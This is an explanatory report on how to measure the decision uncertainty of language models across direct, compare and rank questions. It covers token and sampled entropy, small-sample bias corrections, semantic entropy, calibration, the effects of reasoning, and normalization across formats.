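# Measuring decision uncertainty in language models across direct, compare and rank questions

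## What is decision uncertainty, and what are direct, compare and rank questions?

A language model is a program that continues text, but people also use language models to make choices, such as whether a comment breaks a site's rules, which of two essays is better, or what someone in a difficult position should do. Decision uncertainty is how evenly a model's output is spread across a fixed set of options. It is low when the model picks one option 99 times in 100, and with two options it is highest when the model picks each half the time.

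There are several ways to ask a model about the same choice. A *direct question* asks the model to make the choice, or to judge one item on its own. A *compare question* asks it to compare two options. A *rank question* asks it to put three or more options in order. The uncertainty in the answers often differs between these formats, even when the underlying choice is the same.

### From a prompt to a decision

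A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given a prompt, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. To write text, the software picks one token, adds it to the prompt and runs the computation again. *Greedy decoding* picks the most probable token each time, while *sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Repeated sampling shows how much the answers vary, whereas greedy decoding in principle returns the same answer on every run, even where the top token was only slightly more probable than the next.

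*Temperature* is a number T by which the software divides the scores before it converts them. If z(w) is the score of token w, then

P(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(v)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens v. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* slides describe temperature as the control on the entropy, or spread, of the next-token probabilities. Suppose a model gives the token "A" a probability of 0.8 and "B" a probability of 0.2 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the same scores give 0.94 and 0.06, and at T = 2 they give 0.67 and 0.33. The model has learned nothing in between. A spread therefore means little unless one knows the temperature behind it, and the user cannot always set it: according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores the parameter.

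To read a decision from a model's output tokens, someone has to say which outputs count as which option, and there are several ways to do it. Course slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025) show the simplest, which is giving the model an unfinished sentence about the sentiment of a remark and comparing the probabilities of two words as the next word. With lettered options, one compares the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B". *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) does this for yes/no questions, scoring each question twice with the letters swapped the second time. In that experiment, "A" or "B" was also the most probable token overall for all 384 prompts, so looking only at the two letters never ignored a more probable token. This is not guaranteed in general. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, point to earlier work in which the first-token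 probabilities did not match the answer the model went on to write.

Many commercial models return text but no probabilities, so Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) estimated probabilities from sampled answers in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, which tested 28 models on 1,367 moral scenarios. They defined the probability of an option as the total probability of every text that expresses a preference for it. Since it is impossible to list all those texts, they sampled five or ten answers to each version of a question at temperature 1 and calculated the share that selected the option. They used a set of rules to match answers to options, checking first for an exact match with the requested answer, then for common variants, then for matching word stems.

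Scherrer and colleagues discarded answers that fitted no option. If a model gave no valid answer at all to a scenario in some format, they set the probability to 0.5. This convention is reasonable, but it gives a model that refuses to answer the same score as one that splits evenly between the options. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, distinguished these cases. In one of Huang's protocols, the models stated their decisions in free text, and a second model transcribed each statement as one course of action, the other, or no clear commitment. Transcribing models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the statements that both had scored.

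### One dilemma in five forms

Scherrer and colleagues illustrate their dataset with a salesperson who sees a neighbor's son shoplifting. The salesperson can either call the police or stop the boy without calling them. This report uses this dilemma as its running example. The rank question needs a third option, so the report adds telling the boy's parents.

The table shows the dilemma in five forms. The A/B, Repeat and Compare rows use the survey templates of Scherrer and colleagues word for word, except for the actions. Each prompt begins with the situation, and in the A/B and Repeat templates the instruction comes before the list of options.

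| Form | Question | Instruction | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: A/B | Which of the following would you do? (A) I call the police. (B) I stop him myself. | Respond solely with A or B. | 2 |
| Direct: Repeat | Which of the following would you do? – I call the police. – I stop him myself. | Respond solely by repeating one of the following options exactly. | 2 |
| Direct: rating | How acceptable is it to call the police? | Answer with a whole number from 0 to 10. | 11 |
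| Compare | Do you prefer "I call the police" over "I stop him myself"? | Respond solely with yes or no. | 2 |
| Rank | Put these in order, from best to worst: (A) I call the police. (B) I stop him myself. (C) I tell his parents. | Answer in the form B > A > C. | 6 |

All the forms share the boy, the shop and the first two actions, but most other details differ. The answer is a letter in one form and a whole sentence, a number, a single word or a sequence in the others. The Repeat form omits the labels A and B. The number of possible answers ranges from two to eleven, so the probability of each answer under an even spread depends on the form. The rank question also adds an option, so any difference between it and the other forms may come from the larger set of options as well as from the format.

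Scherrer and colleagues also varied the order of the options, printing each template in both orders to make six versions of every scenario. In the A/B form, swapping the actions changes which letter stands for calling the police. In the Compare form, it reverses the meaning of "yes". Huang notes that a yes/no answer combines the verdict, the answer word and the position of that word in the printed list of answers. If a model's answer changes when the question is flipped, any of the three may be the cause.

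A rating covers only one action, so getting a decision requires asking about each action separately and comparing the ratings. Huang did this with scales of 0–10 and 0–100, and subtracted the rating of the alternative from the rating of the action. Huang then rescaled the difference to run from −1 to +1 and used it as the model's stance on the dilemma.

The question format also includes the text before the question. Some models declined to make moral decisions in the survey, so Scherrer and colleagues added a header that limited the words they could use in their answers and ruled out openings such as "I cannot". The header differed between the three templates because each allowed different answers.

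The A/B form shows two options, as the Compare form does, but it is direct because it asks what to do and the model answers by naming an action. The Compare question gives a statement about how the two actions relate, which the model accepts or rejects, so someone then has to translate "no" back into "stop him myself". A yes-or-no question can also be direct, such as "Do you approve of calling the police?", which concerns only one action.

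### The same formats under other names

Researchers who use language models to grade other models' work classify their prompts by how many texts the grading model sees. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) calls a prompt *pointwise* if it shows one response at a time, *pairwise* if it shows two and *listwise* if it shows many. *LISTK* (Shin, Chang and Nargesian, 2026) uses the same terms for sorting documents by relevance, and treats pairwise prompting as listwise prompting with a list of two. Its listwise prompt numbers the documents, and the model returns a string such as "[4] > [1] > [8]". The rank question above is based on this format.

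These names do not map neatly onto direct, compare and rank. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) defines pairwise judging as having a model choose the better of two texts. This is a compare question because it asks how one text stands relative to the other, as the Compare template does, but the answer may well be "A" or "B", as in the A/B template. Findings about pairwise judging therefore may not apply to yes/no comparisons.

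A third vocabulary comes from *typed decision models*, which appeared in September 2026 when the company TypeSafe released one called Jev. A typed decision model takes a text and one or more questions with declared options, and returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. Tang and Zheng name three properties that set the interface apart:

- The probabilities cover exactly the options in the request, and the caller can declare new options each time.
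- The model can answer several questions about the same text in one pass, each without sight of the answers to the others.
- The probability is itself the product, which other software uses to filter, rank or pass on a case.

OpenAI now offers such an interface too. *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested it along with twelve other systems.

Jev's internals are secret, but some open versions show how a model can do this without generating text. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) describes systems that insert a marker into the input for each option and read one score at each marker. The temperature formula above then turns the scores into probabilities, with options in place of tokens. Callers usually give each option a short label and a written definition, so the labels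 can vary in these models too.

The interfaces share three question types. A *Boolean*, which Jev calls a Noul, returns the probability of yes. A *Choice* returns a probability for each named option. A *Score* places the text on an ordered scale. In *Beveridge* (2026), an open model of this kind, a Score returns a probability for each level and the expected level. The same content can be tested with more than one question type. For example, *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) re-asks a Choice question as a Score with ten levels from completely false to completely true.

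| Format | Moral survey | Model-based evaluation | Typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, choice among options | A/B, Repeat | no standard name | Choice |
| Direct, judgment of one item | not among the templates | pointwise | Boolean or Score |
| Compare | Compare | pairwise | Boolean or two-option Choice about a pair |
| Rank | not among the templates | listwise | no type of its own |

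A caller who wants a ranking from a typed decision model could declare every possible order as an option of a Choice. Jev limits a Choice to 255 options, so this works for five items, which have 120 possible orders, but not for six, which have 720.

### Why the answers spread

Suppose a model splits evenly between calling the police and stopping the boy. There are at least three reasons why it might.

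The question may have no clear answer. Reasonable people disagree about the shoplifter, and an even split may fairly reflect that. An answer can also be uncertain because of chance. Zhou and colleagues describe a bag of 20 tokens, 12 of them red, from which someone has drawn one unseen. The right probability for red is 0.6, and a model that returned 0.99 would be wrong however sure it looked. The bag is a useful example because, unlike with the shoplifter, we can calculate how much spread there should be.

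The model's answers may also vary because it lacks a fact. Suppose the shop has a written policy that staff must call the police, and we ask the model what the policy requires. This question has a correct answer, but a model that has never seen the policy may still split its answers evenly. Adding the policy to the prompt should remove the spread, but no such document would settle whether calling the police is right.

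Finally, the spread may come from the form of the question. Suppose one model gives calling the police a probability of 0.5 in every format, and another gives it 0.95 in the A/B form and 0.05 in the Compare form. Both average 0.5 over the two forms, though the second model strongly favors one answer in each. Large reversals like this do occur. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* reports a test on 32 synthetic cases in which swapping the letters for yes and no reversed the answer in 27 cases under one way of presenting the evidence and in 19 under another.

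Scherrer and colleagues designed their survey to separate uncertainty about open questions from sensitivity to a question's form. In 687 of the scenarios, one action is plainly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian, and at least two of three human annotators had to agree that it was. An even split between the actions in these scenarios cannot be explained by the question being hard. Some models were still uncertain, partly because their answers changed with the wording. However, the survey cannot isolate missing knowledge, because a model that is uncertain in every format gives much the same answers whether the question is open or the model doesn't know enough.

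*Mind the Gap* (2026) compares pairs of values, such as privacy and security, and offers "Equal Preference" and "Depends / Cannot Decide" as answers alongside the two values. The extra options can help because they let a model answer that the question is open. With only two options, it would have to split its answers or lean arbitrarily toward one value. But the extra options also change what the spread of answers means. A model that always answers "Depends" has no decision uncertainty over the four options, even though it has not chosen between privacy and security.

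The distinction matters to anyone who acts on a confidence score, because the remedies differ. Zhou and colleagues imagine a developer who deletes a comment whenever a model puts the probability of abuse above 0.5. Suppose a comment scores 0.55. If people disagree about whether it is abusive, the developer needs a policy for contested comments, or a human moderator. If the model is missing the conversation around the comment, the developer should supply it. If the comment would score 0.3 when the question is written as a Choice instead of a Boolean, the deletion depends on how the developer wrote the question, and neither a moderation policy nor more context addresses that.

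## How is the uncertainty of a single answer computed?

Suppose a model answers the A/B form of the shoplifter dilemma by calling the police with a probability of 0.8 and stopping the boy with a probability of 0.2. The usual way to turn this split into one number is *entropy*, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. Entropy builds on *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability. Calling the police has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.8 = 0.32 bits, and stopping the boy, the rarer decision, has 2.32 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal, with each option weighted by its probability:

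H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ = 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits.

For two options, an even split has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 split 0.47 bits and a 99/1 split 0.08 bits. Entropy changes slowly near an even split, so a 60/40 split still has 0.97 bits. The maximum for K options is log₂ K, so an entropy over six possible rankings needs rescaling before it can be compared with an entropy over two actions. Many papers use natural logarithms and report entropy in *nats*, where one nat is 1.44 bits.

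The probabilities can come from the model's tokens or from repeated answers, and measures other than entropy can summarize them. The table lists the main measures for one fixed format.

| Measure | Formula | What it needs from the model | Value for an 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option-token entropy | −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, with pᵢ from the option tokens | Token scores or probabilities, one run | 0.72 bits |
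| Entropy of repeated decisions | The same, with pᵢ = nᵢ/M | Text of M runs | 0.72 bits if the sample splits 4–1 |
| Semantic entropy | The same, over groups of answers with one meaning | Text of M runs, plus a way to group them | 0.72 bits if the groups split 4–1 |
| Top probability | Largest pᵢ | Either source of probabilities | 0.80 |
| Margin | Largest pᵢ minus second-largest | Either source of probabilities | 0.60 |
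| Stated confidence | The number the model reports | Text of one run | Whatever the model reports |

### Entropy from the option tokens

Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, sets out the token-based method. It takes the score zᵢ of each option's token, ignores the rest of the vocabulary, and rescales so that the options' probabilities sum to one:

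pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where j runs over the options only.

Computing the entropy of these probabilities takes one pass through the network and no generated text. Katz tried the method on four Qwen2.5 models, asking among other things whether a statement expresses a cause. The models strongly preferred "True" for a statement that heavy rain caused flooding. The preference was weaker for "Students who study more tend to get better grades", which reports only a correlation, and it nearly vanished in some versions of the prompt. Katz wrote and labeled the test statements, so the result is more an encouraging demonstration than a validation.

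Rescaling hides how much probability the options had before it. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.08, "B" 0.02, and "I" 0.90, because it is about to write "I cannot advise on this". After rescaling, the options have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is 0.72 bits, the same as for a model that gave them those probabilities originally and gave none to a refusal. Katz acknowledges this loss and compares the method to a forced-choice experiment. Researchers can expose the problem by reporting the options' total original probability, here 0.10, with the entropy. Users of typed decision models have no such total to check.

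Leaving out the rescaling does not solve this. Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers*, took the entropy over the whole vocabulary. In the refusal example, this gives 0.54 bits, lower than the 0.72 bits with rescaling, because the model puts most of its probability on one first word, even though that word is not an option. Whole-vocabulary entropy also counts spelling differences as uncertainty. Many vocabularies hold "A" with and without a leading space as separate tokens, and a model that splits its probability evenly between the two has 1 bit of token entropy but no decision uncertainty. Adding up the probabilities of each option's variants before rescaling is safer.

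The uncertainty also depends on temperature. The scores that produce the 80/20 split give 0.32 bits at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.92 bits at a temperature of 2.

### Entropy from repeated answers

For a model that returns only text, the entropy formula instead uses the share of each answer among M repeated answers, as in the moral survey. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Models Hesitate* with two GPT-4o models and two Claude 4.5 models, taking five answers to each of 130 prompts.

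Five answers to a two-option question can split in only three ways, so the estimate has only three possible values, and 1 bit is not among them. Arana and colleagues argue that this is good enough, because the most useful distinction is between full agreement and any disagreement. That may be true for catching errors. It is not true for measuring how large the spread is, since the estimates also come out too low on average. For a model whose true split is 50/50, the possible results of five draws are:

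| Split in the sample | Chance of this split | Estimated entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1/16 | 0 bits |
| 4–1 | 5/16 | 0.72 bits |
| 3–2 | 10/16 | 0.97 bits |

Entropy estimated from a small sample of answers is too low on average. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the true entropy is 1 bit, but the estimate averages 0.83 bits with five draws and 0.92 with ten. For an 80/20 split, the true entropy is 0.72 bits and the estimate from five draws averages 0.55. In about one in three of these five-draw samples, all the answers agree and the estimate is zero.

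The entropy computed from the sampled shares is too low on average, even though the shares themselves are right on average. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) explains that this happens because entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, meaning its curve bends downward. The entropy of a sample that is too lopsided therefore falls further below the true value than the entropy of a sample that is too even by the same amount rises above it. For large samples, the shortfall is about (r − 1)/(2n) nats, where r is the number of options and n is the number of draws.

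The *Miller–Madow correction*, from 1955, adds this amount back, using the number of different answers in the sample for r. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) applies it to multiple-choice answers. With five draws and both options present, it adds 0.1 nats, or 0.14 bits, which raises the average for a true 50/50 split from 0.83 to 0.97 bits. It is less useful for a single question. A 3–2 split becomes 1.12 bits, above the 1-bit maximum for two options, and a unanimous sample stays at zero even if the model's underlying distribution is split.

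The bias matters in some comparisons but not in others. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) used five draws at each step of a model's reasoning to see whether entropy fell from step to step, and the correction would not have reversed any of its verdicts. But a study can mistake the bias for a real difference if it compares an entropy from five answers with one from ten, or a sampled entropy with one from token probabilities.

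### Grouping answers by meaning

If the model answers in free text, five replies to the shoplifter dilemma may all be worded differently. Counting them as five different answers gives an entropy of log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, the maximum for five samples, as *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) notes. If four of the replies amount to calling the police, those four should be counted as the same answer, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits.

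*Semantic entropy* makes this correction. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues presented it in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect made-up answers. The researcher samples several replies, then uses a second model to check each pair and group replies that imply each other. The researcher then computes the entropy over the groups, weighting each group by the probabilities of its replies or, if those are unavailable, by the number of replies in it.

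When a question has declared options, the groups used in semantic entropy are those options. Arana and colleagues and *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* both point out that semantic entropy then reduces to counting option letters. Its extra computation is worthwhile on open questions such as "What would you do?". Huang's transcribing model similarly sorted answers into groups, but the groups were fixed in advance.

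Open questions make the small-sample bias worse, because a sample can miss whole answers. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) address this with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. The estimate is based on the number of answers that appear exactly once. If n replies fall into k groups, and f of those groups have a single member, the *Good–Turing* estimate of the true number of groups is kn/(n − f). For example, ten replies in four groups, two of them with one member, give an estimate of 4 × 10 / 8 = 5 groups, one of them unseen. The entropy formula then scales down the observed shares to allow for unseen answers and gives extra weight to rare ones.

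McCabe and colleagues refined the estimate of the number of groups and tested it on five models of up to 12 billion parameters and four question sets. The true entropy was unknown, so they measured error against an estimate from 100 replies. With ten replies per question, the uncorrected entropy was too low on average. Their version had the smallest error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Gemma-3-12B on a set of biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 1.79 to 0.69.

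*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) estimates the total probability of all the unseen answers. The method looks for a self-consistent value, meaning that if the unseen answers had this total probability, a sample of this size would be expected to miss the same amount. In simulations with ten draws from 72 distributions, it had the lowest average error whenever there were more possible answers than draws. No method removes the bias entirely, because entropy has no unbiased estimator in general.

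These corrections suit open questions but can give wrong results on closed ones. For five answers to a two-option question, the standard formula from ecology, the *Chao–Shen estimator*, gives an entropy of 1.14 bits for a 4–1 split and 1.02 bits for a 3–2 split. The more lopsided sample gets the higher entropy because the formula treats the single dissenting answer as a sign of further options that do not exist. When the options are declared, drawing more samples is better than applying these corrections.

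Researchers usually judge uncertainty measures by how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. The standard score is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Semantic entropy is now a common baseline with many competitors. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that need only a model's text. It found that none was best in every setting, though methods that combined several signals did well in most. McCabe and colleagues found that their estimate of the number of groups, without computing entropy, detected wrong answers better than semantic entropy did.

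If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero, and better estimation cannot change this. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the answers a model repeated without variation were wrong. On questions where the answer never varies, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.5 by construction, since every answer has the same score. The paper's alternative uses the raw token scores before normalization, on the theory that low scores mark subjects the model has seen little of in training. It reached an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 on the same questions. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a model's answers with those of other models, which disagreed more when the repeated answer was wrong. Both approaches add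 information about error, but the model's own decisions still have no spread.

### The top option and the runner-up

The top probability and the margin are easier to explain than entropy, and with two options all three measures give the same information. For example, if the top probability is 0.8, the margin must be 0.6 and the entropy 0.72 bits.

With three options, the measures can disagree. For example, if telling the boy's parents is a third action, one model might give the three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, while another gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Both models have the same top probability. The first looks more uncertain by margin (0 versus 0.25), but the second looks more uncertain by entropy (1.5 bits versus 1 bit). The margin is better for judging whether a small change would flip the decision, and entropy is better for judging how many actions have a real chance of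 being chosen.

Katz suggests using the difference in surprisal between two options, a variant of the margin. For an 80/20 split, it is log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2 bits. It depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so rescaling them over the options doesn't change it. It also keeps growing where the other measures flatten out, reaching 6.6 bits for a 99/1 split.

When a model answers the same question several times, the top probability is the share of runs that gave the most common answer, which researchers call *self-consistency*. Small samples exaggerate this share. Five draws from a true 50/50 split give an average top share of 0.69, and a single draw always gives 1.

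### Asking the model how sure it is

Stated confidence needs the least access, since the model writes down the number itself. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, asked for a value from 0 to 100 along with each answer, divided it by 100, and averaged it over the runs that gave the majority answer. Wang and Zhang describe a richer version in which the model lists several candidate answers with probabilities that sum to one and, on open questions, includes "None of the above". One can compute the entropy of this list, and the extra entry holds the probability that rescaling would have discarded. Other methods convert a hedge such as "I am not very sure" into a number by rule or with a second model.

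The weakness of this method is that the stated number is also generated text and need not match the model's behavior. A model could call the police in five runs out of ten and report 90% confidence every time. Wang and Zhang warn that stated confidence may reflect a communication style learned in training, and that it is sensitive to the wording of the prompt. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the uncertainty Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stated about its own answers to factual questions had an AUROC of 0.52, hardly better than chance. Letting the model reason about its uncertainty first raised this to 0.66.

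Models trained to reason at length do better. Del and colleagues tested three of them on 17 tasks. A single stated confidence gave average AUROCs of 0.71 in mathematics, 0.74 in the sciences and 0.69 in the humanities. Averaging stated confidence and self-consistency over two runs raised these to 0.84, 0.80 and 0.75, higher than either measure alone achieved with eight runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reviews the wider literature and similarly concludes that prompting alone does not reliably cure overconfidence, but that combining stated confidence with sampling can help.

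For the shoplifter dilemma, the number's meaning is also unclear, because these prompts usually ask how likely the answer is to be correct and the dilemma has no agreed correct answer. By contrast, an option probability of 0.8 means that the model calls the police in 80% of runs.

### When the model reasons before it answers

Token probabilities are harder to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning first. The probability of the final "A" or "B" then depends on the question x and also on the reasoning z that the model has just written. To get the probability of the decision itself, one has to average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

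P(a | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(a | x, z), summed over the possible reasoning texts z.

Suppose 80% of a model's reasoning texts favor calling the police and 20% favor stopping the boy, and the model always gives the matching answer letter a probability of 0.99. The entropy of the final token is then 0.08 bits in every run. Across runs, the model chooses the police 79% of the time, so the entropy of the decision is 0.73 bits. Someone who reads the token probabilities of only one run would conclude that the model is almost certain, and can't tell that another run might have gone the other way.

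*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a vision-language model reasoned and answered, then did both again with its earlier attempts still in its context. The probability of the first answer was meaningful, but after one more round the model's apparent confidence was almost total.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* measured how reasoning affects the spread of judgments in models that grade other models' responses. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's ratings of single responses had an average standard deviation of 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. When GPT-4o had to pick the better of two responses, the spread fell from 0.065 to 0.002. The lost spread had been useful, since judges that scored responses were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons when the researchers took the mean of the ratings.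 For Llama-3.1-8B, scoring one response at a time, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 72.7% to 79.3% when they removed the reasoning. Smaller models that had to choose directly between two responses were usually more accurate with reasoning. The experiment used one greedily decoded reasoning text per question, so it did not measure the variation between texts.

Those judges were ordinary models prompted to explain themselves. *When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) tested a model trained to reason against a version that does not reason. Both versions of the vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered the same 1,000 yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. The entropy of the answer tokens separated wrong "yes" answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.90 for the version that does not reason and 0.49, no better than chance, for the version that does.

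This collapse does not always occur. In Singal's tests, the reasoning model GLM-4.1V-9B kept an AUROC of 0.72 on the same questions, which suggests that training makes a difference. The Qwen model reached 0.66 on a harder set, presumably because its reasoning settled fewer of the questions before the answer. The 0.49 is also based on only 34 wrong "yes" answers. Still, it is safest to assume that an answer token's entropy means something different once a model has reasoned.

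The uncertainty measured for a single run can also depend heavily on where in the text it is measured. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tracked the entropy over possible final answers while Qwen3-4B-Thinking was reasoning. The entropy stayed high while the model explored, then dropped abruptly.

One alternative is to measure the entropy of the reasoning tokens. In Singal's comparison, this gave an AUROC of 0.65 for Qwen and 0.76 for GLM, better than the answer tokens for both models. Repeating the whole run is more direct, since it samples the reasoning along with the decision, but it takes a lot of compute. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per run. In their science tasks, self-consistency reached an AUROC of 0.67 with two runs and 0.76 with eight. They also found that self-consistency worked markedly less well with long reasoning than with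 short, in one model and with the number of tokens held equal.

### Why a good score does not give a probability

AUROC depends only on the order of a model's confidence scores, so a high AUROC doesn't show that the scores match the model's accuracy. A model that reports 0.99 for every right answer and 0.98 for every wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1, even though every answer it gives with 0.98 confidence is wrong. If a model reports 0.7 for every answer and is right 70% of the time, its confidence matches its accuracy, but its AUROC is 0.5 because identical scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

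The second model is *calibrated*: among the answers to which it assigns a confidence of p, a share p is right. A common measure of how far a model falls short is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = E[ |P(correct | C) − C| ], where C is the confidence.

The first model has an ECE of about 0.5 if half its answers are right, and the second has an ECE of zero.

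AUROC and calibration error also diverge in real systems. Jenane and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state their uncertainty. They rewarded the first for matching whether each answer was right and the second for matching a calibrated entropy from repeated samples. On grade-school mathematics problems, which neither version had trained on, the AUROCs were nearly equal at 0.67, but the calibration error was 33% for the first version and 3% for the second.

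Entropy is further from a probability of being right, because it isn't on the same scale. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that some uncertainty measures run from 0 to 1 while others have no upper limit, and that the ECE can't be computed directly for those without a limit. A standard conversion is *Platt scaling*, which fits a curve p = 1/(1 + exp(−(As + B))) from the uncertainty score s to the probability p of an error, choosing A and B on questions with known answers. The curve either keeps or reverses the order of the scores, so it can improve calibration without making the measure any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

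A fitted curve also applies only to questions like those used to fit it. Sychev and colleagues tested token entropy on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, without letting the models reason first. For Phi-4, the AUROC for predicting errors from entropy was 0.73 in biology, 0.55 in mathematics and 0.50 in law, which is no better than chance. All four models they tested were overconfident on the questions where their entropy was lowest.

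Low entropy is not always desirable either. For the bag with 12 red tokens out of 20, the correct entropy is 0.97 bits. The shoplifter case has no known probability or right answer, so no one can fit a curve or compute an AUROC for it. An entropy of 0.72 bits there describes only how the model's decisions are spread in that format.

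## How can the uncertainty of a ranking be compared with that of a choice?

When a model chooses between two actions, 1 bit of entropy means it is as uncertain as it can be. When it ranks three, 1 bit could mean that it always puts calling the police first and splits evenly on the order of the other two. The maximum entropy rises with the number of possible answers. It is 1.58 bits for choosing one of three options, 2.58 bits for ranking all three, which has six possible orders, and 3.46 bits for a rating from 0 to 10. The gap between choosing and ranking grows quickly with longer lists. With five options, the maximum is 2.32 bits for a choice and 6.91 bits for a ranking.

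The top probability has the same problem, since an even split gives 0.5 with two options but 0.17 with six possible orders. In tests of Gemma 4 12B, *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) counted a question as uncertain if the top option's probability was below 0.9. The share of such questions rose from 7% with two options to 29% with 20. A confidence threshold chosen for two-option questions will therefore flag many more questions as uncertain when the lists are longer.

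### One set of preferences, three entropies

The *Plackett–Luce model* shows how one set of preferences can produce different entropies. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. Each option i has a positive strength vᵢ. The first place goes to an option with a probability proportional to its strength, that option leaves the list, and the next place goes to one of the remaining options in the same way. For three options,

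P(i > j > k) = vᵢ/(vᵢ + vⱼ + vₖ) × vⱼ/(vⱼ + vₖ).

*Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model* (2020) describes how the same strengths also give the probabilities for comparisons and choices among fewer options. Option i beats option j with probability vᵢ/(vᵢ + vⱼ), and it comes first in any list that includes it with probability equal to its share of the list's total strength.

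Suppose a model's strengths are 0.5 for calling the police, 0.3 for stopping the boy and 0.2 for telling his parents. The six orders then have these probabilities:

| Order | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| police > stop > parents | 0.5 × 0.3/0.5 | 0.300 |
| police > parents > stop | 0.5 × 0.2/0.5 | 0.200 |
| stop > police > parents | 0.3 × 0.5/0.7 | 0.214 |
| stop > parents > police | 0.3 × 0.2/0.7 | 0.086 |
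| parents > police > stop | 0.2 × 0.5/0.8 | 0.125 |
| parents > stop > police | 0.2 × 0.3/0.8 | 0.075 |

Applying the entropy formula to each question gives:

| Question | Probabilities | Entropy | Maximum | Entropy ÷ maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare police with stop | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.95 bits | 1 bit | 0.95 |
| Choose one of three | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.49 bits | 1.58 bits | 0.94 |
| Rank all three | the six above | 2.42 bits | 2.58 bits | 0.94 |

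The ranking has about two and a half times the entropy of the comparison, although the preferences are the same, because a ranking specifies more. Of its 2.42 bits, 1.49 come from uncertainty about which action is first, and the rest come from uncertainty about the order of the other two.

### Dividing by the maximum

The last column of the table shows the *normalized entropy*, which is H / log₂ K for K possible answers and runs from 0 to 1. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) uses it to compare a model's uncertainty across tasks with different numbers of options. Ecologists use the same ratio to measure how evenly individuals are spread over species (*Diversity in Biology*, 2019).

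In the example, normalizing makes the three formats look almost equally uncertain, as they should. But this works only because the strengths are fairly similar. If they are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the normalized entropies are 0.08 for the comparison of police with stop, 0.10 for the choice of one action and 0.44 for the ranking. The model is nearly certain to put the police first, but it has no preference between the other two actions, and only the ranking requires it to order them. Someone comparing the normalized values might attribute the ranking's higher entropy to its format, when it comes from the model's lack of preference between those two actions.

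Options that nobody would pick also distort the normalized value. Suppose a model splits evenly between calling the police and stopping the boy, and someone adds eight absurd actions that it never chooses. The entropy stays at 1 bit, but the normalized entropy falls from 1 to 0.30. A reader could then conclude that the model is fairly confident, although it is as undecided as before.

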